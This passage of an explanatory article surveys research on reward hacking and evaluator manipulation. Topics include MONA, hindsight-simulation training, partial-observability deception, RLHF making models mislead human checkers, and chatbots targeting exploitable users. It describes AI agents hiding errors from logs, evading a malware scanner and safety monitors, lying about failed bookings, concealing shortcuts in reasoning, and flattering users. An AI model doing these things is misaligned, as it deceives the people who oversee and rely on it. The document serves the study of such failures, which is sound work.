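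Both theorems measure success by the reward in the environment, even if that reward is flawed. In the camera task, the policy that earns the most reward blocks the camera. If the approval perfectly predicted that policy's rewards, the myopic agent would learn to block the camera too. The researchers avoided this by calculating approval from a policy that pushed in only one box.

In January 2025, the researchers advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, and to monitor more closely for reward hacking instead. They expected monitoring to become less reliable as systems grew more capable, particularly if developers also used the monitor's ratings for training. Suppose an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware by email, and a scanner catches the malicious code. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to compress the code so that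 the scanner misses it. The researchers compare this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic. They argue that a MONA agent wouldn't learn to do this, because compressing the code doesn't look more useful to the evaluator than leaving it alone.

Developers must also decide how much the agent may do in one step. A longer step gives the agent more freedom, but MONA offers no protection within a step. For a very capable agent, safe steps might have to be so short that the evaluator would need to approve an enormous number of them.

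### Objections to myopic training

Myopic training does not by itself determine what an agent learns. For any approval function $M$, there is a reward function that makes a far-sighted agent choose the same actions:

$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. For example, suppose the evaluator gives an action 5, and the best action available afterward would get 4. With $\gamma = 1$, the new reward for the first action is 5 − 4 = 1. A far-sighted agent adds the 4 that it expects to collect later and values the action at 5, exactly as the evaluator did. If the two kinds of training can produce the same behavior, the safety of MONA must come from how the evaluator arrives at $M$. The equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence the feedback, so it doesn't apply to agents that can tamper with their ratings.

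An evaluator's forecasts can also expose her to manipulation. Suppose a company asks an agent for a series of weekly reports, and an evaluator rates each report before the agent writes the next. To judge whether the first report is a good start, she has to predict the later ones. If she predicts them in detail, perhaps with the help of a simulation, their arguments may persuade her before the agent has made them, and she may then rate the first report highly for leading to them. If her predictions are too vague for that, they may also be too vague to guide complicated work, such as laying the foundations of a building whose upper floors the agent will design later. To use forecasts safely, she would have to foresee enough to direct useful plans but not enough to fall for manipulative ones, and it is unclear whether she can.

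Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that MONA's errors should be less dangerous. Rewards for distant outcomes encourage an agent to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as resources. Single-step hacking is more likely to produce merely useless behavior. An evaluator who slightly misjudges a plan may still object when the agent tries to take over a server it doesn't need, whereas a small error in a reward function could favor the takeover without anyone having approved it. This argument is weaker if the evaluator wants ambitious results, since she may approve the takeover because she expects it to help.

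Another objection is that myopic training could still produce a far-sighted agent. *Non-myopia stories* lists six ways this could happen. For instance, a model might imitate people who plan ahead, or its objective might include an estimate of future consequences, as MONA's does by design. *Open Problems with Myopia* adds that an agent concerned only with the present might still act for the future if it reasons that later copies of itself will make the same choice.

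Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA does not rule out an agent thinking about its own goals within a single step and choosing an action that commits its later selves to them. They respond that MONA's training gives no incentive to do this, though an agent might do so anyway because of goals it acquired another way. They credit the concern largely to discussions such as Richard Ngo's 2020 essay against myopic training.

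### Approving what worked before

Forecasts usually draw on past results, so approval based on a forecast can still depend indirectly on outcomes. An evaluator who approves only actions she understands will reject some that work for reasons nobody has figured out. If she instead approves actions because similar ones turned out well, she can accept some of these, but any mistakes in how people measured the earlier results will also affect her approval.

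Suppose the company with the customer database judges a cleanup by running a program that counts errors. One earlier agent happened to store bad entries in a format the program couldn't read, so the error count fell. An evaluator who relies on this history will approve the same method next time, and myopic training will reinforce it. No agent planned to fool the program, but the evaluator learned from the outcomes in the agents' place, which led to the same kind of hack that ordinary reinforcement learning might have found.

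People who make all their own decisions can fall into this trap too. The risk is greater when a training process supplies the actions, because it tries far more of them than a person would and keeps those that score well, even if they do so only by fooling the error counter.

The evaluator can't ignore past results altogether, since she would have little else to base a forecast on. She could check how people measured each earlier success, or ask the agent to explain why its method works. But an explanation gives the agent another chance to persuade her, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can make single-step hacking more likely.

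## Shopping advice rated before and after the purchase

In the loan task, basing approval on outcomes brought back the hacking that a forecast had prevented. The opposite happens with shopping advice. A chatbot that helps people choose a television can earn a high immediate rating by raising a customer's hopes, but it loses that advantage if she rates it after finding out what she bought.

Liang and colleagues turned this observation into a training method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS). It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots on people's ratings or comparisons. In RLHS, a language model simulates what the customer does after the conversation and how that turns out before the evaluator gives feedback. In the database example, this is like replacing swayed approval with a rating given after an inspection,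 with the record locked.

### Whose beliefs each rating depends on

Suppose a conversation leaves the customer in a state of mind $z$, which includes her beliefs about the products. Let $s$ be a possible state of the world, such as which televisions have which features. $EU(s, z)$ is the benefit she can expect if the world is in state $s$ and she acts as a person in state of mind $z$ would. In slightly simplified notation, Liang and colleagues define two values:

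$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\big[EU(s, z)\big].$$

The *foresight value* averages over $b$, the customer's beliefs after the conversation. The *hindsight value* averages over $P^W$, the probability distribution given by a *world model*, the program that simulates the outcome and has internal state $z^W$.

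The conversation affects both values because $z$ influences what the customer buys, as an adviser is supposed to do. In the foresight value, $z$ also determines how likely she thinks each state of the world is. The adviser can therefore raise this value by making her more optimistic about the products, even if her purchase gets worse. The same problem arises with a separate evaluator whose beliefs come from reading the conversation.

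Designers can keep the world model's beliefs about the products independent of the conversation, for example by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. Those beliefs may still be wrong, but nothing the adviser says can make them less accurate.

### A customer who needs an 8K television

Liang and colleagues score a purchase from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks a required feature scores −1. A purchase that meets the requirement scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scores 1.

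Take a customer who must have 8K resolution in a shop where none of the three televisions offers it. If the adviser admits this, she buys nothing and gets 0. If it falsely recommends one of them as the cheapest 8K set, suppose she believes the claim with probability $p$. She then expects the purchase to be worth

$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p) \cdot (-1) = 2p - 1.$$

With an invented value of $p = 0.9$, her expected gain is 0.8. If her rating matches her expectation, the lie earns 0.8 and the honest answer earns 0. She would buy only if she expected to gain, which requires $p > 0.5$, so any lie that persuades her to buy also earns a better rating than the truth.

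If she rates the adviser after learning that the set isn't 8K, the lie scores −1, however convincing it was. If the outcome is simulated instead, the lie scores $2w - 1$, where $w$ is the probability the world model assigns to the set being 8K. The honest answer scores higher as long as $w < 0.5$, so the simulation doesn't have to be perfect.

In this situation, an adviser trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, while one trained with hindsight said that none did.

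In another conversation, two sets did have 8K, at $1,860 and $1,438. The catalog didn't specify the resolution of a third, at $1,010. The adviser trained on immediate feedback recommended the third as the cheapest 8K option. The one trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set, which was worth 1 to the customer. The $1,860 set would have been worth 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

### How much hindsight is enough

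Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how many steps of results an evaluator needs to see. It makes three main assumptions:

- The reward at each step lies between a minimum $\underline{r}$ and a maximum $\bar{r}$, and later rewards count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.
- The evaluator sees $N$ steps of results and judges them by her real preferences.
- She compares two conversations with some randomness, and is more likely to choose the better one the larger the difference between them. If the difference is $\Delta$, she prefers the first with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ measures how consistent she is.

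If $\Delta$ is the difference she would find with unlimited hindsight, then with $N$ steps her probability of preferring the first lies within

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\Delta \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}\right)\right).$$

The term after ± is the most the unseen steps could change the comparison, and it shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\beta = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$. With unlimited hindsight, the evaluator picks the better conversation 73% of the time. With $N = 50$, the possible error is about 0.09, so the figure must lie between 71% and 75%. With $N = 0$, which Liang and colleagues equate with ordinary RLHF, the possible error is 18, and the figure could be almost anything from 0% to 100%.

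The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for immediate ratings, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. It also doesn't cover persuasion, because it concerns results that arrive too late for the evaluator to see and assumes that she judges correctly whatever she does see. The case against persuasion rests on the two definitions of value.

### Simulated shops, restaurants and courses

The experiments covered online shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses. In each conversation, the adviser could see a table of eight features for each of three options, but the customer had to ask about them. The catalog left some features unspecified, so the adviser could invent them.

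The advisers were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. It also gave the feedback, by comparing conversations with advisers from two stores and choosing the more satisfactory one. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

They used two main training methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the adviser to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the adviser from the comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1:

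| Method | Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

On average, customers who consulted either adviser trained on immediate feedback did worse than if they had bought nothing. A purchase is worth at least −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in the restaurant and course tasks, while hindsight training improved utility.

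The adviser's true utility stayed positive with a much weaker simulator. It was 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own PPO training, compared with 0.18 when the larger model simulated them. This fits the argument that errors in the simulation do less damage if the adviser can't influence them.

The hindsight in the table was partial, which left some room for deception. One adviser trained this way told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher met their requirement. A $770 one did too, but the customer had no way of finding that out.

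Training on shopping alone also affected other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up facts, Llama-3-8B had an average accuracy of 0.44 before training, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. A measure of how far its answers shifted to match a user's preferences rose slightly from 0.685 to 0.700 with RLHF and fell slightly to 0.667 with RLHS. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later tested the RLHF-trained models for indifference to truth and reported a systematic increase. That study used a different measure but the same models, so it isn't an independent replication.

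### Two hundred human shoppers

A language model had supplied the training feedback, so Liang and colleagues checked it against people's judgments. In ten shopping scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the majority always preferred the same store as the model. The model's purchases and other actions matched people's 95% of the time.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to try the advisers. Each participant received one shopping scenario with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and was randomly assigned an adviser trained with either immediate feedback or hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and received answers generated in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the adviser from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the adviser again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item,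 and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The worse adviser scored only 0.05 higher in the first ratings and 1.06 lower in the second. A developer who compared the advisers by asking customers at the end of the chat would have had no reason to choose the better one. The first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility for the adviser trained on immediate feedback. They did correlate significantly for the adviser trained with hindsight, presumably because its customers had more accurate information when they gave their ratings.

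The differences in later ratings, utility and regret were all highly significant, but the setting was artificial. Participants shopped to meet someone else's requirement, and the task typically took about five minutes. They learned the result almost immediately, so the study can't show how well people judge advice whose effects take months to appear.

The study also doesn't compare approval-directed agents with reward modeling. Both advisers were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on a simulated customer's comparisons, and the difference was whether the customer had seen the outcome before making them. In the PPO experiments, the adviser learned from a reward model under both kinds of feedback. The results are therefore evidence about the timing of feedback, which a developer could change in either scheme.

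### Why the loan agent did worse with outcomes

The shopping and loan experiments look similar as causal diagrams. The adviser's reply influences a customer's purchase, just as the loan agent's summary influenced a frozen model's decision. In both experiments, the result determines the score, and the agent has a control incentive on the decision that follows its output.

The experiments differ in how an agent could get a good score. In the shop, the main problem was a single misleading reply. Once the customer had chosen a television, the adviser could not change whether it had 8K resolution, and the utility scale measured what she wanted, so seeing the outcome corrected her false belief. The loan agent shaped the outcome that was scored, and it could score higher by using nationality, which was forbidden. Approval given after seeing that outcome therefore had the same flaw as the score.

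A change to the television example produces the same reversal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the catalog wrongly lists a 4K set as 8K. The world model relies on the catalog and gives the set a 95% chance of being 8K, so buying it scores 2(0.95) − 1 = 0.9 in the simulation. An independent expert reads the adviser's recommendation before the purchase. She knows that the manufacturer makes no 8K sets, so she puts the chance at 10% and gives the recommendation a score of −0.8.

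| Who is mistaken? | Score before the purchase | Score from the simulated outcome | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer, who is also the evaluator | 0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| The world model, while an expert evaluates | −0.8 | 0.9 | −1 |

Admitting that the shop has no 8K sets scores 0 in all these cases. In the first row, hindsight feedback trains the adviser to be honest, while foresight feedback trains it to lie. In the second row, hindsight feedback trains it to recommend the mislabeled set. The adviser can't cause the catalog error by what it says, but if it sees enough products in training, it can learn which errors raise its score.

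### The case for foresight with better oversight

Farquhar and colleagues classify *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear, as single-step reward hacking, which MONA can't solve. They prefer foresight approval for superhuman systems, so they have to rely on other defenses against sycophancy, such as tools that help evaluators judge an action.

In the 8K example, such tools would be enough. If the evaluator could check an accurate catalog before rating the adviser, she would know that the recommended set wasn't 8K and score the lie at −1 without waiting for the purchase. The customer's ratings failed because she lacked a fact that was already available, so she didn't need hindsight to learn it. The choice between such tools and hindsight matters more when nobody can look up the answer, for example when a student asks whether she will finish a difficult course.

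Without such help, the human shoppers didn't notice the problem. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacking is often easier to detect than multi-step hacking, but the two advisers' first ratings were nearly equal, which shows that ordinary users may still find it too hard to detect. Their proposal depends on an evaluator who knows more than the person receiving the advice.

Some other ways of limiting sycophancy don't require hindsight. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how training increases sycophancy when agreeable but false answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards. It derives a correction that keeps the model as close as possible to the result of ordinary RLHF without letting it become more sycophantic than the original model. That could prevent training from making an adviser worse, but it doesn't require any improvement on the original model,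 and developers would need to recognize sycophantic answers to apply it.

The two sides also disagree about what happens as the evaluator sees more of the future. In the theorem by Liang and colleagues, each additional step brings her judgment closer to the ideal because she judges every result correctly. Farquhar and colleagues assume that the measure of success may be flawed, so each additional step gives the agent another opportunity to exploit that measure.

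A developer could combine the approaches by showing simulated results to an evaluator who hasn't read the conversation. The adviser couldn't persuade her directly, and she could reject a result that the customer had been talked into liking. But the adviser could still exploit errors in the simulation, and the evaluator might not recognize a harmful result if the adviser's plan was too complicated for her to follow.

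Neither experiment tests whether foresight approval would be safer for superhuman systems. The shopping advisers were much smaller than the model that evaluated them, and a frozen copy of the loan agent's model monitored the agent's summaries. The shopping experiments also had no deliberately flawed outcome measure, so they couldn't show whether hindsight training would lead an adviser to exploit one.

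### Ratings and outcomes from real users

Data from deployed systems support part of the argument for hindsight. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of the chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. It found that users rated conversations more favorably than average when those conversations could distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions.

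When there were signs that harm had occurred, ratings were sometimes below average and sometimes above it. Conversations in which users acted against their values received far fewer positive ratings than average. Some of these users had sent messages drafted by the chatbot and then written that they regretted it. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, apparently because they hadn't noticed the mistake, so later feedback helps only if events reveal what went wrong.

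These comparisons are limited because the signs of harmful action often included regret, which makes low ratings unsurprising, and because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts and selected the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the share of selected answers that were potentially disempowering. The reward model was less biased toward such answers than the raw ratings might suggest, but it didn't reliably discourage them either.

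*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) uses "alignment myopia" to mean relying on users' immediate preferences at the expense of their long-term welfare. This differs from myopic optimization. *Position* (2026) gives a practical reason for relying on immediate preferences: comparisons within a single session are easy to collect, whereas developers rarely measure long-term outcomes and struggle to turn them into frequent training signals.

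Past events provide real outcomes without a wait. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a forecasting model on past events while hiding all information from after the forecast date, then scores the forecasts against what happened. The model can't influence these outcomes because they occurred before it made its forecasts. Shopping advice is harder to train this way because a shop's records don't show what would have happened if a customer had received different advice and bought something else.

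*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) uses a delayed outcome, whether users return, to train Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. A model estimates the probability of return from each completed conversation, so persuasive wording could affect the estimate, as it could not with a simulator that never sees the conversation. Users might also return because they have become dependent on the chatbot, so the researchers combine the estimate with signals related to users' welfare to limit how training can raise the return rate. They cite evidence that people who use Ash more show greater improvement on a depression questionnaire, but this could also be because people who were already improving were more likely to keep using it.

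## Feedback from people who can be misled or changed

Users who keep returning to a chatbot may have come to depend on it, which is a change in what they want. The shoppers who bought the wrong television wanted the same thing throughout, but had inflated expectations of what they were buying. An agent can raise its ratings through either kind of influence, without touching the stored scores that the apple-gathering agents moved:

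- *Misleading the evaluator* means controlling what she sees, and therefore what she believes the agent did. In a causal influence diagram, it adds the path action → observation → rating.
- *Changing the evaluator* means altering what she wants. It adds the path action → preferences → rating.

An agent can't raise its score from a frozen reward model by changing people's preferences, because the model was trained on ratings they had already given. It can still get a high score with misleading logs or answers if the model scores the same kind of logs or answers that those people saw. Changing an evaluator's preferences therefore mostly harms approval given while the agent acts. Misleading her can harm both schemes, and sometimes harms the frozen model more.

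### An evaluator who sees only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches an agent when its evaluator sees only part of what happened. Suppose the events $\vec{s}$ have a true value of $G(\vec{s})$, but the evaluator sees only the observations $\vec{o}$. She forms a belief $B$ about which events could have produced them, and rates the agent by

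$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec{o})}\big[G(\vec{s}')\big].$$

If the same events always produce the same observations, RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policy that looks best, meaning the one with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$.

The evaluator's *overestimation error* is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, and her *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to the policy that is truly best:

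- *Deceptive inflation:* the agent looks better than the best policy would, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- *Overjustification:* the evaluator underestimates the agent less, but the agent does worse. It has given up too much to make its work visible.

They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best one does not look best, the agent must show at least one of these failures.

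Their main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, another software package. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts 6. The evaluator reads only the log, which looks the same after a hidden failure as it does when the agent stops after installing the drivers. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, and an evaluator who sees such a log thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure.

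| Plan | True value | How it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | 1 − 0.5(6) = −2 |
| Install CUDA and log any errors | 0.5(11) + 0.5(−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any errors | 0.5(11) + 0.5(−5) = 3 | 0.5(11) + 0.5(−2) = 4.5 |

Training selects the plan that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. Hiding errors looks better to the evaluator than logging them only while her suspicion is below 5/6, so a more suspicious evaluator would prevent this.

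An evaluator's suspicion can also lead the agent to choose a worse plan. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the best plan is to stop after the drivers. But an evaluator whose suspicion is 90% values stopping at −4.4. It values trying the installation with full logging at −2.5, which is that plan's true value, and hiding errors at slightly less. The agent therefore engages in overjustification by attempting an installation that will probably fail, just to prove that it isn't concealing a failed one.

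The 50% example also reverses the usual advantage of a frozen model. A model trained on the evaluator's ratings of logs would keep scoring hidden errors above honest logging, so the agent would keep hiding errors, which has a true value of 3. An evaluator who is still giving feedback might discover a few hidden failures and become suspicious enough that the agent returns to honest logging, worth 3.5. She could also read each command before it runs and, if she understood the part that suppresses errors, would rate that plan 3 and honest logging 3.5. If she neither discovered the failures nor understood the command, the frozen model and continued feedback would both yield 3.

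Developers could instead try to correct for what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues simulated four settings in which ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy, and this correction led to the best policy in three of them. It failed in the 50% example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers can infer only an average of the two outcomes' values from the evaluator's comparisons. A reward function that greatly overvalues suppression fits her feedback as well as the true one does. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because similar ambiguity remained. The correction also requires a good model of the evaluator's beliefs, and developers would rarely have one.

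### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Evaluators can also be misled when they see the whole answer, if they lack the time or skill to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two language models of about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

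For the reading questions, the researchers trained the model against one of two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and one based on general chatbot comparisons. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, close to the 0.63 between two people's judgments.

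The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after |
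|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after RLHF, although the models' accuracy barely improved. The students who checked programs spent slightly longer on those written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the change. But these programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded answers for being actually correct, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

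These people's judgments did not affect the models' rewards. In a diagram of the training, no path runs from an answer through their beliefs to the score, so the models had no control incentive on those beliefs. The models still misled people because the reward had the same weaknesses as people's judgments. A frozen reward model keeps those weaknesses, and an agent can learn to exploit them without interacting with an evaluator.

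### A penalty on the model's own account

More recent evidence concerns evaluators who rely on what a model writes about its own work. Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's reasoning, the notes it writes before answering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

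The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts missing from the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If shortcuts increased by 26%, the number missing from the reasoning roughly quadrupled.

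The reasoning had the same role as the installation log. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer, and it learned to mention fewer. Freezing the grader would not have removed this incentive, but in a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect might differ elsewhere.

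Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes the incentive in a more general setting, where an agent earns rewards for completing a mission and penalties when a monitor catches it breaking safety rules. As an invented example, suppose breaking a rule adds 4 points and getting caught subtracts 10. Breaking the rule then raises the agent's expected reward whenever the monitor catches fewer than 40% of violations. More training can make this worse by teaching the agent to evade the monitor. Baum argues that a better monitor would help but wouldn't remove the underlying problem, and that an agent able to recognize safety training might learn to follow the rules only during that training.

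### Chatbots that learn which users to exploit

The evaluators in these cases were wrong about what the agent had done, but their preferences stayed the same. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots in situations where the user's own state could matter too. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training. In each round, they collected conversations with simulated users and retrained the model on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, but took different forms:

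- *Booking a trip.* The booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. This is misleading the evaluator.
- *Advice on a risky choice.* The user was undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking. Simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. This adds the path advice → user's choice → user's experience → later rating.
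- *Therapy.* Some users already wanted encouragement for harmful behavior and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. The chatbot could gain without changing their preferences, as long as it could tell who they were.

Of these tasks, the advice task comes closest to changing the evaluator, but it changed users' experiences within a short conversation, not their lasting preferences. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that its setup was unrealistic.

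In one version of the therapy task, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A developer who looked at average behavior would probably have missed the problem.

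Countermeasures had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy task, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task, instead of lying to users, the chatbot learned to discourage them from booking, which is harder to detect.

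The chatbots' written reasoning also changed, even though training had not included any. When the researchers asked for it afterward, the chatbots almost always justified the harmful encouragement as good for the user. This limits Google's remedy, since reasoning can be misleading even when nobody penalizes it. Baum argues that rewarding outcomes can favor such motivated reasoning even if the reward never depends on the reasoning.

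Simulated users gave all the feedback in these experiments. The later study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues found that real users gave potentially harmful conversations above-average ratings, but it didn't test whether training on those ratings would teach a model to target particular people.

### Posts, opinions and clicks

Content recommendation gives the agent more time to change people. In the three-node diagram by Everitt and colleagues, an agent that maximizes clicks can get more of them by changing the user's opinions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation in which a Q-learning recommender learned to polarize users with its early recommendations so that they would click more reliably on later ones.

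The repair scores the agent on clicks predicted from the user's original opinions. Posts can still influence the user's opinions, but the influenced opinions no longer affect the score. This repair first appeared in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), an earlier version of the paper with that diagram.

A commenter on a forum post about the fix gave an example in which a site offers a user up to five posts in a row, and the user leaves after the first one they don't click. The user has a 50% chance of clicking each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking the first panda post, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they are certain to click any panda posts after it.

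| Sequence | Expected real clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.5 + 0.25 + … ≈ 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0.4 + 0.16 + … ≈ 0.66 |

An agent that maximizes real clicks shows pandas, while the repaired agent shows cats. The commenter described the repair as creating a kind of myopia. A myopic agent would also show cats here, even if it maximized real clicks, because the first cat post is more likely to get a click than the first panda post.

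The two remedies lead to different choices if a post changes the user before that post is scored. Suppose the headline alone makes the user fond enough of pandas to raise the chance of a click from 40% to 60%. A myopic agent scored on real clicks then shows the panda post, while the repaired agent still predicts 40% and shows the cat post.

### Influence without an incentive

An agent can still influence the user after its incentive to do so is removed. As the commenter pointed out, if every available post would change the user's opinions, those opinions will change whichever post the agent chooses. Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* raises a more serious objection, that the agent may keep choosing the manipulative option.

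In their example, a mobile game matches new players with stronger opponents to sell them weapons. A longsword and a more expensive, flashier weapon are equally good, but after losing to someone with the flashy weapon, a player overrates it and buys it. Under the repair, the agent predicts what the player would buy if they still had their original ranking of the weapons and everything else were unchanged.

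If the flashy weapon is also a sword, the repair works. Either match teaches the player how to use swords, so only the ranking differs. But if the flashy weapon is a mace, losing to it also teaches the player how to use a mace. The player's ranking and skills now change together:

| Case | Ranking of weapons | Skills learned | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent has a longsword | Original | Sword | Longsword |
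| Opponent has a mace | Favors the mace | Mace | Mace |
| Case the repaired agent must predict | Original | Mace | Never observed |

The data fit both the theory that players buy according to their ranking and the theory that they buy whatever they have learned to use. If the agent adopts the theory about skills, it predicts that the player in the last row will buy the mace and arranges the same manipulative match as before. Its diagram has no path from the influenced ranking to the score, but the player's skills substitute for that ranking.

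More data might not solve this, because the missing combination may occur only in unusual people. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how well the mace performs but buys it for its looks. The agent might then base its treatment of all players on that artist.

One of the researchers behind the diagrams replied that the absence of a control incentive had never meant that a variable was safe from influence. To make this clearer, they renamed the concept an *instrumental* control incentive, meaning that the agent influences something as a means to its goal. The researcher also accepted that there might be further subtleties when two variables carry the same information. The new name clarifies what the diagram claims, but it doesn't protect the player in the mace example.

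*Discovering Agents* (2022) questions whether the repaired recommender has lost its incentive to influence people. On one plausible reading, the recommender would adapt its behavior if posts began to influence people differently, which suggests that it influences them in a goal-directed way. This could happen if developers trained the click model on people whom earlier posts had already influenced. The ordinary diagram would not reveal this because it shows how variables affect one another, but not how a change in one rule (such as how posts alter opinions) might change another (such as how the model predicts clicks).

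A user's original opinions are also hard to determine in practice. A recommender usually has to infer them from clicks, often by grouping similar users, and those clicks may already reflect its influence. The commenter thought that learning from only one post per user would avoid this, but it would discard most of the training data.

### When freezing the reward model protects people

Whether approval or a frozen model is safer depends on how the agent gains from influencing people. In the table, "live approval" means ratings that evaluators give while the agent acts, and "exposed" means that the agent can raise its score by influencing or exploiting people.

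| How the agent could gain | Live approval | Frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding errors from an evaluator who sees only logs | Exposed | Exposed |
| Hiding errors from an evaluator who reads and understands each command beforehand | Protected | Exposed if its training data were ratings of logs |
| Changing preferences before the current rating | Exposed | Protected |
| Changing preferences before later ratings | Exposed if the agent plans ahead | Protected |
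| Finding users who already reward harmful answers | Exposed | Exposed if it scores answers using the user's profile |

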